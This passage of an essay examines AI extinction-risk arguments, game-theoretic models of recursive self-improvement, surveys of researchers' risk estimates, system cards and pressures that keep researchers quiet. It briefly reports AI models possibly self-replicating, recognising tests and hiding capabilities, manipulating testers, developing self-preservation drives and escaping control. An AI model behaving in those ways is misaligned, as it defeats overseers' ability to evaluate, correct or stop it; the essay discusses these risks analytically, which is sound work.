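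Conitzer concluded that the participants had different outcomes in mind. If self-improvement leads to a much more powerful version of current AI that stays mainly in the digital world, better cybersecurity is a sensible precaution. It would be much less adequate against AI that runs factories and builds robots, although people might still be able to follow that AI's reasoning. In the most extreme outcome, AI would understand the world in ways that people can't, and it couldn't get useful feedback from them even if it tried. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. He isn't sure that anyone has thought hard about which outcome to expect, and he would like clarity about that before anyone starts. He considers leaving the alignment research to AI a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

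Conitzer then analyses a simple game in which two developers each decide whether to press a button that starts recursive self-improvement. Pressing it brings a developer a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both of them. If only one presses, that developer gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If both press and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2*r*, and if neither does, both get 0. Whatever the other developer does, pressing changes a developer's own result by 1 − *r*, so each is better off pressing whenever *r* is below 1. When *r* is between one half and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each developer does best by pressing but both end up worse off than if neither had.

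The damage may not add up, however. If recursive self-improvement is going to end humanity whoever starts it, a second attempt makes matters no worse, and each developer gets 1 − *r* when both press. Conitzer works through examples with *r* at ¼, ¾ and 1½, and his formulas also give the result for other values:

| Expected damage *r* | If the damage adds up | If it doesn't add up |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Both press and both gain | Both press and both gain |
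| Between ½ and 1 | Both press and both lose | Both press and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither presses | Either neither presses or both do |

Conitzer illustrates the last case with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but the risk is so high that either would go without them if they lived there alone. If one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by abstaining, because a fire would burn down the whole house. Conitzer thinks they could get into this absurd position by habit, if they had always lit tiny candles and the shops suddenly sold only large ones. AI developers may be in a similar position, since each expects the others to keep going as before.

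What an account of the risk could achieve depends on which game the developers are playing. The neighbours might only need to agree that the danger is serious and trust each other to act on it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both developers can fully understand the risk and still press the button, so they also need an agreement that someone can enforce. The game also leaves out everyone who isn't a developer. A company that counts only the damage to itself will use a much smaller *r* than the public would.

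Nobody knows *r*, and Conitzer worries that his own story about candles makes the danger sound better understood than it is. He holds that nobody can assert that recursive self-improvement is safe while its risks are so poorly understood. For the same reason, nobody can assert that it will end in disaster.

### The break-even sum

The earlier comparison for a one-year delay also applies to a longer one. Suppose speaking up leads to a two-year delay that causes two million deaths, roughly the upper estimate for driverless cars. Two million is 1/4,000 of the eight billion lives at stake, so speaking up saves more lives than are lost, on average, if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 4,000.

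If all the harms and benefits of a warning come from the delay it might cause, the chance of that delay doesn't affect whether the benefits outweigh the harms. A warning with a one-in-ten chance of causing the delay has a tenth of the expected harm and a tenth of the expected benefit of one that is certain to cause it. The size of the original risk does matter, as it did for a one-year delay, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is.

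The sum leaves out how hard it is to know what a delay would do. Developers might spend the two years making models more capable but no safer, in which case the delay would not reduce the risk. It could also increase it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that superintelligence might protect people from other threats, such as dangerous synthetic biology, and a delay would leave them exposed for longer. Computing hardware might also pile up during a delay and make later progress more abrupt. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it otherwise.

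*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a stranger reason to expect warnings to backfire. In its economic model, the risk of extinction makes people prefer consuming now to saving for a future that may never come, so acknowledging the risk can weaken their incentive to prevent it. This is a theoretical possibility, not an observation of how people respond to warnings, and some people who fear extinction have responded by paying for research to prevent it.

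Small changes in a guess can reverse the answer. If the delay has a 50% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000, a 20% chance of raising it by the same amount, and a 30% chance of having no effect, it saves 2.4 million lives on average. That is more than the two million lives lost because of the delay. If the chance that it helps is 40%, and the chance that it has no effect is also 40%, it saves only 1.6 million. Nobody knows enough about the effects of a delay to tell those two cases apart.

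The difficulty remains even if we count future generations. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth, which would lower the threshold from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in five billion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which compares continuing all science with pausing it for a year, similarly treats the end of civilisation as the loss of practically all future value. These larger stakes make a helpful delay look far more valuable and a harmful one look worse by the same factor, so they don't help anyone judge which kind to expect.

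Researchers' duty to give the public an account doesn't depend entirely on whether the account would do more good than harm. A surgeon who suspects that a nervous patient will refuse a beneficial operation still has to describe the risks. Someone who thinks researchers have a similar duty can accept that an honest account might do more harm than good on average, although enough harm would presumably change their mind.

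### Who has to prove what

Many sceptics think this argument puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because people who allege a danger should have to show that it exists. The philosopher Richard Chappell met this objection after publishing a deliberately minimal case for concern, *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He claims only that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that such a risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions. The 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance of extinction. If superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, a 1% chance of its arrival would mean a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction.

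In the discussion under the post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one reader objected that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that whoever makes the claim has to supply it. Chappell had stressed earlier that saying something will happen is very different from saying there is a credible chance of it, and that distinction greatly weakens the objection. After the progress of 2025 and 2026, putting the chance of superintelligence in the next few years below 1% would be an extraordinary claim. Chappell's claim about survival is harder to assess, and a sceptic can reasonably ask him for a mechanism.

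Some lawyers would shift the burden of proof to AI developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who heard New Zealand's 1995 attempt to continue its case against French nuclear tests. He found it logical to reverse the burden of proof when irreversible damage threatens, because the party responsible may hold most of the necessary information. The paper applies his reasoning to AI developers, who should fully understand the threat from a product before they sell it. But Weeramantry was dissenting, and the paper also discusses a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty allows governments to regulate but doesn't oblige them to. His reason is also a better argument for disclosure than for a ban, since developers can share the information they hold.

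Researchers can give a useful account of AI's dangers without estimating how likely they are. This answers a different objection, that people who are good at building AI may be bad at judging its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor point to research in which experts on a subject made worse forecasts than people trained in forecasting, which is a good reason not to treat a famous researcher's estimate as a measurement. But a chemist at a factory can tell the neighbours what is in the tanks and what happens if one leaks, without knowing the odds of a leak. Researchers can likewise tell the public things that outsiders can't, such as what their systems did in tests, which failures they can't explain, and what they would do if a system escaped.

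Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of similar extinctions. Nor does anyone have a theory for calculating the risk, as astronomers do for asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and a good track record doesn't show whose judgment of extinction to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without it showing in their scores.

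This argument seriously weakens any policy based on the break-even sum, which depends on a difference of 1 in 4,000. It equally weakens confident claims that the risk is negligible, such as the forecast of zero that Hayes gave Kruel. Narayanan and Kapoor still think the burden of evidence falls more heavily on people who give high estimates, because campaigners use those estimates to justify limits on freedom. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a company that builds something potentially dangerous also imposes a controversial belief, that the risk is acceptable, on people who can reasonably reject it. Requiring the company to explain that belief would restrict it much less than a ban would.

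They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. More cautiously, they advise adopting policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Requiring developers to publish what they know about their systems' failures would be an example. The objection in Noema that planning around distant forecasts is impractical would not apply to this policy, because the failures are in systems that people already use.

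### Impact statements, system cards and an international report

Researchers already give some accounts of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement of their paper's broader impact, and the next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. The Gradient's *In Favor of Developing Ethical Best Practices in AI Research* calls it reasonable to expect researchers to think about the broader implications of their work, and suggests starting with the ethical concerns in their own subfield. Requiring a statement can prompt academics to consider a question they otherwise never would. But researchers usually write the statement after finishing the work, and it covers only one paper. If a catastrophe results from thousands of small advances, every researcher can truthfully say that their own paper made little difference. ACM (2022)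 recommends impact assessments before developers deploy a system, which is at least early enough to affect the decision.

A system card is a document in which a frontier lab describes a new model's abilities, the tests it ran and the failures it found. This is much closer to the account that researchers owe the public under this argument. Häggström discusses an early example, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which the company considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI concluded that it "is probably not yet capable of" this, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The wording reminds Häggström of the physicists' report on setting fire to the atmosphere. OpenAI released the model even though it had told the public what might go wrong and admitted that it wasn't sure.

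Häggström also explains why the tests behind a system card can't prove that a powerful model is safe. Testers can't try every situation users will put the model in. A clever enough model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe, which is a problem if it is good at manipulating people. A lab can admit all this in the card, but it also profits from the model, chooses what to leave out of the card, and limits what its staff may say elsewhere. It also tends to publish the card when it releases the model, which is too late for outsiders to object.

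The International AI Safety Report is more independent. Governments commissioned it after the British summit of 2023, Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. They reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well the safeguards work, and they described their disagreements. Readers will learn more from it about what could go wrong than from any one company's system card. But its writers can't force a lab to show them anything, and they don't make policy recommendations. People also can't learn from a review of the whole field what a particular lab plans to build next, or what would make that lab stop.

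*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require safety researchers to be radically transparent, let others try to break their safety claims, and regularly audit their own uncertainty. Outsiders could then check researchers' accounts of their work more easily. But the code is for safety researchers, and the researchers who make models more capable have the most to explain.

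## What researchers say when they do answer

Perhaps researchers have explained so little because they know the danger is small. People who build a technology can sometimes tell that a feared disaster won't happen, and outsiders would then be wise to believe them. If AI researchers know this about AI, surveys should show that most of them put the danger close to zero and that those who know the subject best worry least.

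### The quarrel of 2016

Etzioni argued in a September 2016 article in MIT Technology Review that his colleagues weren't worried. The subtitle said that few of "the people who should really know" saw AI as a threat to humanity. He was criticizing the poll by Müller and Bostrom, whose results Bostrom had used in *Superintelligence*.

His evidence was a single survey question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces. In March the AAAI had sent Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers, and asked them when "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who replied, all anonymously, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so by his count 92.5% of those who replied agreed with him.

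Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, then used the answers to draw a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought that even the dates in his own poll were probably too early. Etzioni's method therefore counted two of the best-known people warning about superintelligence as seeing no threat from it. By the same reasoning, Dafoe and Russell wrote, people should ignore climate change.

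According to Dafoe and Russell, Müller and Bostrom did ask the hundred most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. "On balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than extinction, so the 15% is not an estimate of extinction risk. The result is still hard to reconcile with Etzioni's subtitle.

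The 20 fellows who answered "never" are better evidence for Etzioni's position, because someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has a good reason not to fear it. They made up a quarter of a distinguished group surveyed in 2016. The 54 who chose "more than 25 years" might have held any view of the danger.

### A median of 5%

AI Impacts asked about extinction directly in October 2023, in the survey that Dietterich refused to take. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, found about 20,000 email addresses, and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to only a random subset of the 2,778 respondents.

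One group of 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kestin and Soares (2026) quote the mean in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* for comparison with their own survey. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 74%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, although only four answered above 5%. The median better describes a typical respondent, though people who want to sound alarming tend to quote the mean.

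Two other groups answered slightly different questions about extinction. Nearly all respondents also gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five possible long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What the question asked about | People who answered | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
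| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine and so seem more probable, but a gap of four percentage points between two groups of this size could also be chance. The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference, because people answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them say 10% or more.

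The last row is odder. Respondents had to assume that the machines would exist, which should have raised their answers, but the mean was only 9%, well below the 16.2% for the question without that assumption. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably leaves people with less to give to the worst one. Dietterich's objection to the assumption is sound in principle, but it doesn't apply to the 16.2%.

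These are framing effects, like those in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The two ways of asking when machines will outperform people at everything still produced different answers in 2023, 17 years with one and 34 years with the other. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Seeing examples of the odds of other unlikely events lowered their estimates nearly a millionfold. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but nobody has shown that they are immune to this effect.

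Even if a median of 5% shows only what researchers think, it is strong evidence against the idea that the field knows the danger is negligible. On the broadest question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

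More experienced researchers weren't much calmer. Of those with more than 10,000 citations, 56% saw a substantial risk, at least 5%, of an extremely bad outcome, as did 48% of those with 20 years or more in their field. Long experience seems to go with slightly less worry, perhaps because these researchers remember earlier promises.

Earlier surveys generally produced lower numbers. Grace and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%. In 2022, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Karger and colleagues asked about extinction by 2100, without counting disempowerment. The AI experts in their study gave a median of 3%, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term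 events, gave 0.38%. That gap supports the view that AI researchers overestimate the danger, but not the view that they know it to be small and are too polite to say so.

The 2023 survey also helps to explain how people can take the danger seriously and still dislike talk about it. AI Impacts gave some respondents Russell's argument that advanced AI will do what people ask for instead of what they want. Of these, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Separately, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings. A researcher can believe that the problem is real, that it can wait, and that most people who bring it up are confused. Even so, 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, compared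 with 49% in 2016.

### The researchers who didn't reply

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the survey. The other 85% may think differently, and the resulting error is called non-response bias. If 47% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the others did, to 92%, if all of them did.

Neither extreme is likely. In a more realistic case, where researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share would be about 31%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 64%. A strong bias could change the headline figure, but only an extraordinary one would make this survey evidence that almost nobody in the field is worried.

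Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias. In their invitations they mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people's views about extinction wouldn't affect whether they replied, although anyone could look up the organisers and their earlier surveys. When they compared samples of people who had and hadn't replied, researchers in industry were only 61% as common among those who had. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Neither difference should matter much, because industry and academic respondents gave the same median for extinction and highly cited researchers answered much like the rest. Only about one in ten respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so most respondents weren't enthusiasts for the subject.

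These checks can't distinguish a professor who answers from one with the same job and number of citations who deletes the email because she thinks the subject is silly. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. If all of them put the risk below 10%, including them would lower the share who put it at 10% or higher from 47% to about 40%.

A bigger problem is the survey's age. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, but respondents answered it in October 2023, before the advances of 2025 and 2026. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. Kestin and Soares note that by 2025 AI systems were good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted.

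Researchers who have watched this happen may not be more worried now, because people can expect powerful AI sooner without expecting it to be more dangerous. In the earlier surveys, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, while the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

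### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

Krueger complains that AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments for existential risk. Field (2025) tried to test this with a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements about AI and their own familiarity with various technical terms.

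The ratings formed two clusters. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that its operators could always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". People with the opposite view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", tended to think that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. LeCun and Russell disagree in roughly this way, and evidently so do researchers who never argue about it in public.

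The clusters are tendencies, however, and many people fit neither. Field's abstract reports that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while the results section gives 77%. But 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. It is sensible to hold both views, just as a doctor can think that newspapers exaggerate a disease and still want specialists to study it.

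Field claims that the least concerned researchers were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. The survey asked about "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument about subgoals that Russell made against LeCun. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another term was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

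Researchers who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, and its square, the usual measure, implies that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The sample also included a handful of safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They know terms like this from their work and were much more worried than everyone else, so a few of them could produce a good part of the correlation.

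Researchers can also know an argument without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, more than twice as many as knew the term for the reasoning behind this. Some had clearly come across the idea elsewhere or worked it out themselves.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, which would mean that learning the arguments makes people worry. But the cause could easily run the other way, because people read about what already worries them. Similarly, people who know the most about astrological houses are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that sceptics would believe in it if they read more. Something else, such as having colleagues who discuss AI safety, could also produce both familiarity and worry.

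Field's own study included an experiment that could have helped to settle this. Each participant read Russell's summary of the danger, one of two warnings by other writers, or an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted only slightly towards concern, and the shift wasn't statistically reliable. This is some evidence against the idea that the sceptics only lack information. But only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 for each of the four texts, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes' reading also doesn't usually change a professional's view of their own field.

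Kestin and Soares found a bigger effect on members of the public at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin raised objections. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. So hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least for that evening and among people who chose to attend. Before the event, though, people who knew more about the subject weren't noticeably more worried than those who knew less, which doesn't fit well with Field's correlation.

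AI Impacts' survey also leaves cause and effect unclear. On the extinction questions, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it, but Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject a lot because they are concerned. The survey's tables conflict on the broader question of an extremely bad outcome. One shows 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving it more than a 10% chance. Another puts the median for both groups at 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The smaller gap, on the extinction questions, is safer to rely on.

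In both surveys, respondents who had engaged most with the subject were more worried. That is enough to reject the claim that researchers dismiss the danger because they know the arguments especially well, but it doesn't show that the others would change their minds if they read more. To find out whether concern or study comes first, someone would have to ask new doctoral students about the risk before they had studied it and then follow them for several years.

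### One main worry or one of the gravest risks

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and for asking them to put a probability on a danger the organisers had chosen. They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and jobs with 7.1%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype.

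The survey received 4,260 usable responses from researchers in 92 countries in June and July 2024, but O'Donovan and colleagues had emailed 99,516 people. Their stated response rate of 7.6% includes people who started and didn't finish, and the responses they analysed came from about 4.3% of those they invited. Non-response bias is therefore at least as serious a worry here as in AI Impacts' survey, since the people who replied were willing to write about their concerns without payment.

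The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control", which covers keeping AI in line with human values, separately at 4.0%, along with advanced AI at 2.0% and human disempowerment at 1.0%. Someone who wrote that humans will eventually lose their power to AI systems would not have counted towards existential risk, although this is half of what AI Impacts asked about. The four categories add up to at most 10.4%, because one answer could belong to more than one of them. That is still a minority, and about as many as named malicious use. A fair comparison would also merge the categories for misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which together covered nearly a quarter of the answers.

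For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Such automation would lead to recursive self-improvement.

Both results can be right, partly because the studies asked different things. A person has only one greatest worry but can consider many risks grave. A researcher might be certain that AI will spread false information and also see a 5% chance that it will end civilisation. Without contradicting herself, she may well write "fake news" on the UCL form, give AI Impacts the median answer, and tell an interviewer that automated AI research is among the gravest risks. AI Impacts' respondents showed the same pattern.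 When asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario.

The interviewees also distinguished automated AI research from extinction. In 18 of the 25 interviews, they said it would make other dangers from AI worse, and in 17 they feared it would outpace people's ability to understand or control AI. Six worried about a company or country gaining a permanent lead, which O'Donovan and colleagues would probably have classed as concentration of power. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

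The two studies also asked different people. The UCL team wrote to researchers who had published papers in four broad areas of AI, including scientists who only use AI tools and social scientists who study them. Field and colleagues wanted people who knew about automated AI research, so they searched for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", approached participants in relevant workshops, and found 10 of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations. They invited 182 people. Someone who thinks the whole idea is nonsense was unlikely to be on the list and had little reason to accept. Krueger, one of the three authors, publicly argues that extinction is likely. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, with the AI model Claude helping to sort some of them. The 20 out of 25 is therefore no guide to the proportion of all AI researchers who feel this way, but the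 study does show what many people close to the work think, and why.

Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected serious obstacles. This doesn't fit well with O'Donovan and colleagues' argument that people are surer about a technology when they are further from it. More than three quarters of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations, at some distance from the most capable models. The lab researchers have seen more of what these models can do, but they also chose to join companies that bet on rapid progress, so that experience isn't the only reason for their confidence.

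O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. A researcher can think this and still be quite afraid of AI. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Researchers who resist talk of catastrophe may be defending benefits they believe in, as Etzioni was, without knowing of any reason to think catastrophe unlikely.

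### Whether researchers want to slow down

Some AI researchers who see a risk of catastrophe still don't want slower progress. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent put the risk of extinction or something similar at 5%. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster progress.

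Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That would put them close to the American public, 64% of whom think AI is developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The difference between 35% and more than half is not a reliable measure of the change, because frontier development is only one part of global AI progress. Someone may want a few companies to slow down while hoping the rest of the field speeds up. The comparison also depends on which researchers took part and what other answers they could choose.

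*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter asking for tools to pace AI development, lists 1,171 employees of frontier companies, though The Next Web counted roughly 1,400. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Even people who want to go faster for now could support building tools for pacing development. The signatures don't show what proportion of these companies' researchers agree, because those who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign.

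## What keeps researchers quiet, and what makes them speak

A researcher who tells a manager or a television audience that the risk of extinction is 5% can lose friends, money or a job, while giving the same figure on a survey form carries no such risk. These pressures may explain some of the silence that researchers put down to scientific caution. They are hard to study because people rarely admit to them and may not notice them, so most of the evidence comes from individuals describing their own experience.

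### Standing, money and loyalty

Many researchers evidently fear for their standing among colleagues. One of the people Kruel emailed would say more only in a bar, and the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement thought worries about such dangers were hard to voice. Neither example shows what happens to people who do speak. Google fired Margaret Mitchell after she protested about the departure of Timnit Gebru, who had led its work on ethical AI. San Francisco Public Press quotes Mitchell as saying that she was terrified of never getting another job in tech, and that her name had been "scarlet lettered". She did find other work. Her research concerned present harms, so people who talk about extinction aren't the only ones who face this kind of pressure.

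There is much weaker evidence that fear of losing research funding keeps researchers quiet. The history of the AI winters makes it a reasonable guess, and Conitzer predicted that colleagues would dislike moving a tenth of the AI budget to research on social effects, but he wasn't reporting an actual reaction. The incentive has also partly reversed since then. If Marcus is right that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, a young researcher may now find it easier to get funding by taking the danger seriously than by dismissing it.

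Russell suspected that experts who called superhuman AI impossible were defending their field against an attack. A story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, retold by the journalist Garrison Lovely in The Obsolete Newsletter, gives his suspicion slight support. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, and brought several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to back him up. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his "would do the world harm". So at least one executive wanted less talk of danger to protect his company's reputation, and researchers helped him. This doesn't show that LeCun said anything he didn't believe, and he has argued the same view in public for years.

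### The discomfort of doubting one's own work

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio described in 2023 a pressure that can come from researchers themselves, even if no colleague or employer applies it. He had worked on AI since 1986 and gave little thought to its misuse for most of that time, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. When he later read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on keeping AI under control, he understood the argument but hadn't "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He went on feeling good about his work while "looking the other way".

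When ChatGPT came out, Bengio's first reaction was to look for its failures. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and he now gave it 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. That forced him to ask whether his own research was doing good. Most people want to see themselves as good, he writes, so they tend to brush such thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. (The BBC ran a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone.)

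Leading scientists rarely describe their own evasions so frankly, but this is one man's memory, written after he had changed his mind. His essay also contains a simpler explanation. Even an entirely honest researcher would have seen little reason to worry if he thought human-level AI was a century away, and Bengio changed his mind because of a new machine. In the AI Impacts survey, the most cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else. If discomfort were the main cause of silence, we would expect them to be the least worried, because they have the most to regret.

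Bengio warns that self-serving bias can affect both sides, himself included. A scientist who has publicly questioned their life's work would also find it painful to learn that there was never any danger.

He borrows an example from Dafoe to show that someone can keep quiet without a bad motive. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that the conservative thing was to play this down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. AI researchers train as scientists, so Fermi's caution about what he claimed probably comes to them more naturally than Szilard's caution about what might happen.

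### Contracts and the law

The evidence about employers is firmer because contracts are written down. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. The company wanted him to promise never to disparage it. He refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned, and OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, told a Senate committee that departing employees who didn't sign the agreement would lose all their shares. Those who did sign couldn't tell anyone about it, which helps explain why outsiders took so long to hear of it.

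In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that claimed a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report crimes and the risks the signatories feared weren't illegal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter as part of an industry pattern in which executives support a safety team for a while, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and cut its funding. Some of the team's members speak out, and the company then dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everybody's responsibility.

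Kokotajlo also described subtler pressure to Fortune (2024). He spoke of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. Unlike the claims about the exit agreements, this account rests on one former employee's word, and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

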